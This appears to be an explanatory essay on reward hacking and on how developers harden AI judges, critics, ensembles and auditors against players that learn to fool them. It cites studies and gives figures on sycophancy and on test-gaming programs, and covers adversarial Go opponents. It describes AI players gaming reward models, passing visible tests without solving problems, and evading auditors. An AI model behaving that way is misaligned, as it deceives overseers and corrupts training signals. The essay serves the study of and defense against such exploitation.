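One of Arcadia's examples shows how a critic can be right for the wrong reason. The player had proposed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a line, the formula gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. In one critique, the critic miscalculated the answer as 6 and found no error in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic miscalculated it as 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to 0. That verdict was correct, but a judge that had checked the calculation would have found a mistake in the critique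 too.

### What the judge still has to be able to do

A judge with a critic no longer needs to find errors itself, but it must still tell real errors from invented ones. Suppose the judge accepts every answer unless the critic convinces it of a flaw. Let c be the share of wrong answers it rejects, and b the share of correct answers it rejects because of an invented flaw. The judge's false-positive rate is then 1 − c and its true-positive rate is 1 − b, so training favors correct answers, on average, only if c is greater than b.

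A more capable critic can raise both c and b. If c is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a stronger critic raises c to 0.95 but also raises b to 0.9, the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so its acceptance is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. The capability gap therefore still matters if it helps the critic invent flaws that the judge mistakes for real ones.

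How much it matters depends on the kind of flaw. A judge that can't solve a grid puzzle can still see from one square that the proposed rule gives the wrong color. For flaws like this, b stays low however capable the critic is, which may be why debate helped across such wide gaps on the puzzles. But if a critic objects that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption, the judge may need much of the player's expertise to decide who is right.

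Telling the judge the truth may not be enough either. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones quite well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdict. People may follow an exchange better than weak models do, which is the conclusion stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

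With debate, exploitation therefore still depends on a capability gap. The gap that matters is now between the critic's ability to make a false objection convincing and the judge's ability to check it, rather than between the player's and the judge's ability to solve the problem. Neither training experiment tested a wide gap of this kind. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems and the trained player about 75%, and the critic had at most 150 words to mislead the judge.

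## Training the judge against attempts to fool it

A critic helps the judge with each answer but leaves the judge's own errors in place. Developers can try to remove those errors by training the judge on answers that fool it. They usually do this in a loop:

1. Search for answers that the judge overrates.
2. Label these answers as bad.
3. Retrain the judge on data that include the new labels.
4. Search again, and repeat until the search finds nothing.

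If developers run this loop only before the player's training starts, the hardened judge makes fewer errors but is still fixed. If they keep updating the judge while the player trains, the argument's assumption of a fixed judge no longer holds.

### Combining several judges

An older defense combines several judges without repairing any of them. Developers train the judges from different random starting points or on different parts of the data, then average their scores, sometimes subtracting a penalty when the judges disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that early work, including 2023 papers by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

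Errors that the judges share can produce this pattern. Suppose each of three judges overrates 1% of answers, and 0.1% of answers fool every judge because the judges learned from the same data. If an answer needs a high score from all three, it takes about 1,000 answers to reach the 63% risk that a hundred answers carried in the earlier example. Adding more judges hardly changes that number, because the shared 0.1% remains. Zhou's panel of three judges, which a player learned to fool, had the same problem.

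Disagreement between judges is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained two judges on the same data in different orders and treated a much larger reward model's scores as the true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers written to make the judges disagree. Penalizing disagreement throughout training may therefore add mostly noise, but very strong disagreement can help find overrated answers.

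### Finding overrated answers without an answer key

Bukharin and colleagues built their hardening method, Adv-RM, on this observation. They train a language model, the attacker, to write answers that the target judge scores above the starting player's average but a second judge scores very low. They keep only the answers on which the two judges disagree unusually strongly. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same question, label the ordinary answer as better, and add the pair to the training data. Once they have about 1,000 pairs, which is enough for one round, they train a new judge from scratch.

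The method assumes that an attacker's answer is probably bad if it looks unlike the judges' training data and one judge gives it a very low score, but nobody checks whether it is.

The attacker started as a model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers first tried it on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion. According to human annotators, its attacks succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. As in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a small model misled much larger judges. Each judge overrated a different kind of obviously defective text, and attacks on one judge rarely worked on another.

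The researchers then hardened judges of 8 billion parameters and trained players of the same size against them. The players kept improving for two to three times as many steps with a hardened judge as with an ordinary one. In a separate experiment that used a larger reward model to measure quality, hardening raised peak quality only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline. This benefit would have been hard to predict from a standard test of reward models, on which the hardened judge scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%. Two rounds of hardening tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

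After two rounds, the attacker could no longer fool the judge, and further rounds added little. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained player worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses any answer that all the judges overrate. The judge may therefore still have had errors that this kind of search could not find.

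### What a hardened judge still gets wrong

Later work found many such errors. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked a 3-billion-parameter judge. They edited a bad answer step by step, keeping changes that raised its score, until it scored higher than a good answer. They then hardened the judge with a combination of methods that covered three of the four types of attack in the table.

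| Type of attack | Success before hardening | Success after hardening | Part of the hardening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | Yes |
| Word changes guided by the judge's own weights | 95.3% | 64.7% | Yes |
| Word changes suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | No |
| Adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer | 2.3% | 0.03% | Yes |

Hardening barely reduced the success rate of the one type of attack it did not cover, although this attack then needed 83 edits on average, up from 49. The success rates are high partly because the attacks could test over 100,000 edited versions of each answer. In ordinary training, hardening helped only modestly. When a language model compared players trained against the hardened and the original judge, it preferred the player trained against the hardened judge in 46% of cases and the other in 40% to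 43%. The player trained against the hardened judge also stayed closer to its starting point.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the judge as it is and add a second model, the auditor. The auditor reads the judge's internal activations, the numbers the judge computes on the way to a score, and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. A practice player, the hacker, learns to earn high scores without alerting the auditor, while the auditor learns from the hacker's attempts. The researchers then freeze the auditor and train the real player on

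score × (auditor's probability)^γ,

where γ sets how severe the auditor is. With γ = 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89, the average for genuine answers in one test, keeps 79% of its score. An answer with a probability of 0.21, the average for exploits, keeps 4%.

The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter player exploited the judge under different defenses. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means writing programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem.

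| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Ensemble of judges | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Judge hardened with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Judge retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Judge with auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of Adv-RM to biases that both of its judges had learned from the same data. The auditor did best, but the player still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as it had before training. An auditor trained on sycophancy or on overlong answers was little better than chance at detecting gaming, so an auditor may need examples of each new type of exploit.

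According to Beigi and colleagues, retraining the judge is a one-time fix that the player can eventually get around, whereas the auditor works throughout training. But the auditor is frozen too, so the judge and auditor together amount to another fixed judge, and the player might find errors in the combination if it trains for longer.

Another method, *HARVE* (2026), edits a judge without retraining it. It compares the judge's activations on good answers with those on exploits that fool it, then removes the features typical of the exploits from the score calculation. This takes little compute but requires examples of the exploits beforehand.

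### Updating the judge while the player trains

If the judge keeps learning during training, developers don't have to guess in advance which of its errors matter, because the player's answers reveal them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that alternate between training the player to raise its score and training the judge to resist being fooled. Some of these methods work without new human labels at every step.

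The survey also warns that the player and judge can settle on a shared error, producing reward hacking that is harder to detect. This could easily happen if the judge learned from its own verdicts, because it would label answers it overrates as good, and retraining would reinforce the error. The survey concludes that even an adapting judge still needs human preference data from outside the loop.

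*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes a method, which comes with a guarantee, for using outside preferences to correct a flawed reward written by a person. The method also starts with a reference player that may be mediocre, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. In each round, the method trains a player on the current reward, a person compares that player's behavior with the reference player's, and the method learns a correction to the reward. Where the person prefers the reference player's behavior but the reward ranks it lower, the correction mostly lowers the reward for the trained player's behavior.

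The guarantee is that if a round of repair leaves the trained player unchanged, that player is at least as good as the reference player. The reason is simple. The repaired reward agrees with all the comparisons, and by that reward nothing is better than what the trained player does. Therefore, none of the comparisons can have favored the reference player. This rules out the strongest form of exploitation, in which training leaves the player worse than a known alternative, but it requires demanding conditions:

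- The person never makes a mistake, and judges behavior by how far each action falls short of the best possible one.
- The comparisons cover everything that either player might do.
- The repaired reward fits every comparison.
- Training finds the best possible player for each reward.

The theorem doesn't show the player will ever stop changing. A second theorem limits the player's total shortfall from the best possible player over T rounds to roughly a multiple of √T, so running 100 times as many rounds cuts the limit on the average shortfall to a tenth. That theorem assumes true quality is a weighted sum of known features, and it doesn't cover the simplified version the researchers tested.

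The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin treatment, with simulated preferences based on the true reward. The final players beat the reference player in all four. But in the insulin task, the player eventually got worse when the researchers stopped repairing the reward and trained on it for longer. The repaired reward was good enough for the players used to repair it, but it still had errors that a player could learn to exploit with more training.

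### Judging the next generation of players

Hardening a judge takes a lot of resources, so developers would like to reuse it with more capable players. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges carry over to newer models. They trained judges on answers from four older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style math problems, then tested them on answers from five generally newer models that solved 42% to 50%. The judges had to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model.

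All nine combinations of three judges and three training methods did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But judges trained on the newer answers did better on them in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data also contributed. Training an old judge further on the newer answers helped too. With one training method, it reduced the three judges' drops from 5.5, 1.6 and 3.2 points to 2.9, 0.4 and 0.8.

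In 17 of 18 cases, the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had trained on. The largest drop was 10.2 points.

Nobody had trained these judges to resist exploits or trained a player against them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that such training loses its effect. Still, if a judge's ordinary skill weakens when the player changes, its resistance to particular exploits is unlikely to carry over without retraining. Singh and colleagues could retrain their judges easily because the problems had known answers.

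### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

The best evidence that a few rounds of hardening are not enough comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won 97% of their games, although it plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then fail to detect that the stones could be captured.

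Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was already in place, because the developer of the Go program KataGo had added positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an opponent to beat the program and then training the program to beat that opponent. For the third, they built a program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

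| Defended program | New opponent's win rate | Program's search effort per move |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Trained on more known attacks, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the last opponent in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against an opponent from outside the series | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

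Search effort is the number of positions the program evaluates before moving, and KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

The defenses had some effect. After each of the nine rounds, the program beat the opponent it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, given enough search. The opponent from outside the series won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. But training that opponent took less than 5% of the computing power used for the program. Most of the new attacks were also variations on the original ring. A human who understands one version can easily defend against the others, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

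Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that defense can work. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. A faster way to find many different attacks might therefore make the program robust.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

Like a fixed judge, a Go program can perform excellently on average and still make rare, serious errors. The Go results are therefore evidence that fixed systems can be exploited, but they don't support a capability gap beyond which exploitation is unavoidable, because the opponents that beat the program were far weaker than it was.

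A judge has an easier job than a Go program in some ways. The Go opponents trained only to beat a particular program, one of them for about 1,400 GPU-days. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about nine GPU-days, on faster chips, for an ordinary judge and player. Developers can also limit how far training moves a player from its starting point, and they can send suspicious answers to a person, whereas a Go program has to choose each move by itself and can lose the game with one blunder.

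In other ways, a judge is harder to defend than a Go program. Go allows only a limited number of moves each turn, whereas a player trying to fool a judge can write almost any text. More importantly, the rules of Go determine who won, so the defender automatically gets a correct label for every game. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed unusually favorable for robustness, and they expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks.

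### Removing errors faster than players find them

Hardening succeeds only if it removes errors faster than new ones come within the player's reach. Suppose a judge has 100 kinds of error that the player could exploit, and each round of hardening removes half of them. After seven rounds, less than one is left on average. If five new kinds also come within reach each round, the total levels off at 10, and with 20 new kinds per round it levels off at 40.

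Retraining the judge can introduce new errors. A more capable player can also expose new ones, because it may write overrated answers that the previous player could not. A judge with almost no errors left for one player to exploit could therefore have many for the next.

Bukharin and colleagues stopped finding errors after two rounds, while Tseng and colleagues still found them after nine. This may be partly because Bukharin and colleagues tested their hardened judges with the same search method that had supplied the training examples. Tseng and colleagues also trained an opponent from outside the series, and it beat the defended program in most games at a moderate level of search. A developer should therefore test a hardened judge with attackers that weren't used to harden it.

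Developers only need to remove the errors in the judge that the player could learn to exploit before training stops. This is easier if a penalty keeps the player close to its starting point.

### Labeling answers beyond the judge's ability

Finding an answer that judges disagree on doesn't show which judge is right. Someone or something has to supply a correct label, and the capability gap matters again if the answer is too difficult for the judge to assess.

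Some training labels can be produced without being able to solve the problem. Tamber and colleagues train their judge not to score a damaged answer above the original, a rule that applies however advanced the answer is. The same method could work for subtler mistakes. For example, a developer could introduce an error into a correct proof and label the result as worse. But the developer needs a correct proof to start with, and the introduced errors may not resemble those a strong player makes.

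Adv-RM assumes that answers far from those written by experts are likely to be bad, as Bukharin and colleagues argue. This is reasonable while the player is weaker than the experts. It becomes less reliable as players improve, because a player that surpasses the experts will also write unusual answers that are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers that Adv-RM labels as bad are actually good. Training would probably still work with that many wrong labels. If a much stronger player raised the number to 500, half of the labels would train the judge to reject good answers.

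A larger language model may not be a reliable source of labels either. Human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter judge, but Llama 405B, nearly six times as large, confirmed only 24%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Llama 405B had to give the same verdict with the two answers in either order. Still, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks sometimes fooled it too.

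People can label answers more accurately than the judge because hardening needs relatively few labels. A team of 50 experts, each spending a full day per answer, could label 1,000 answers in four working weeks. They could run experiments, look up sources and consult each other, none of which a judge can do when it scores millions of answers during training. The gap that matters is then between the player and this team, and it may be much smaller than the gap between the player and the judge.

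But the team has limits too. In the earlier example, the judge can solve 60 of 100 problems. Suppose the experts can settle 85. Their labels can then correct the judge's errors on 25 problems it can't solve. For the other 15, the experts can only go by how convincing an answer looks, and if they label a convincing wrong answer as good, retraining teaches the judge to reward it. As the player improves, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will fall among those 15 problems.

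Labels are most reliable on tasks with an answer key, such as the math problems used by Singh and colleagues, but those tasks don't need a judge.
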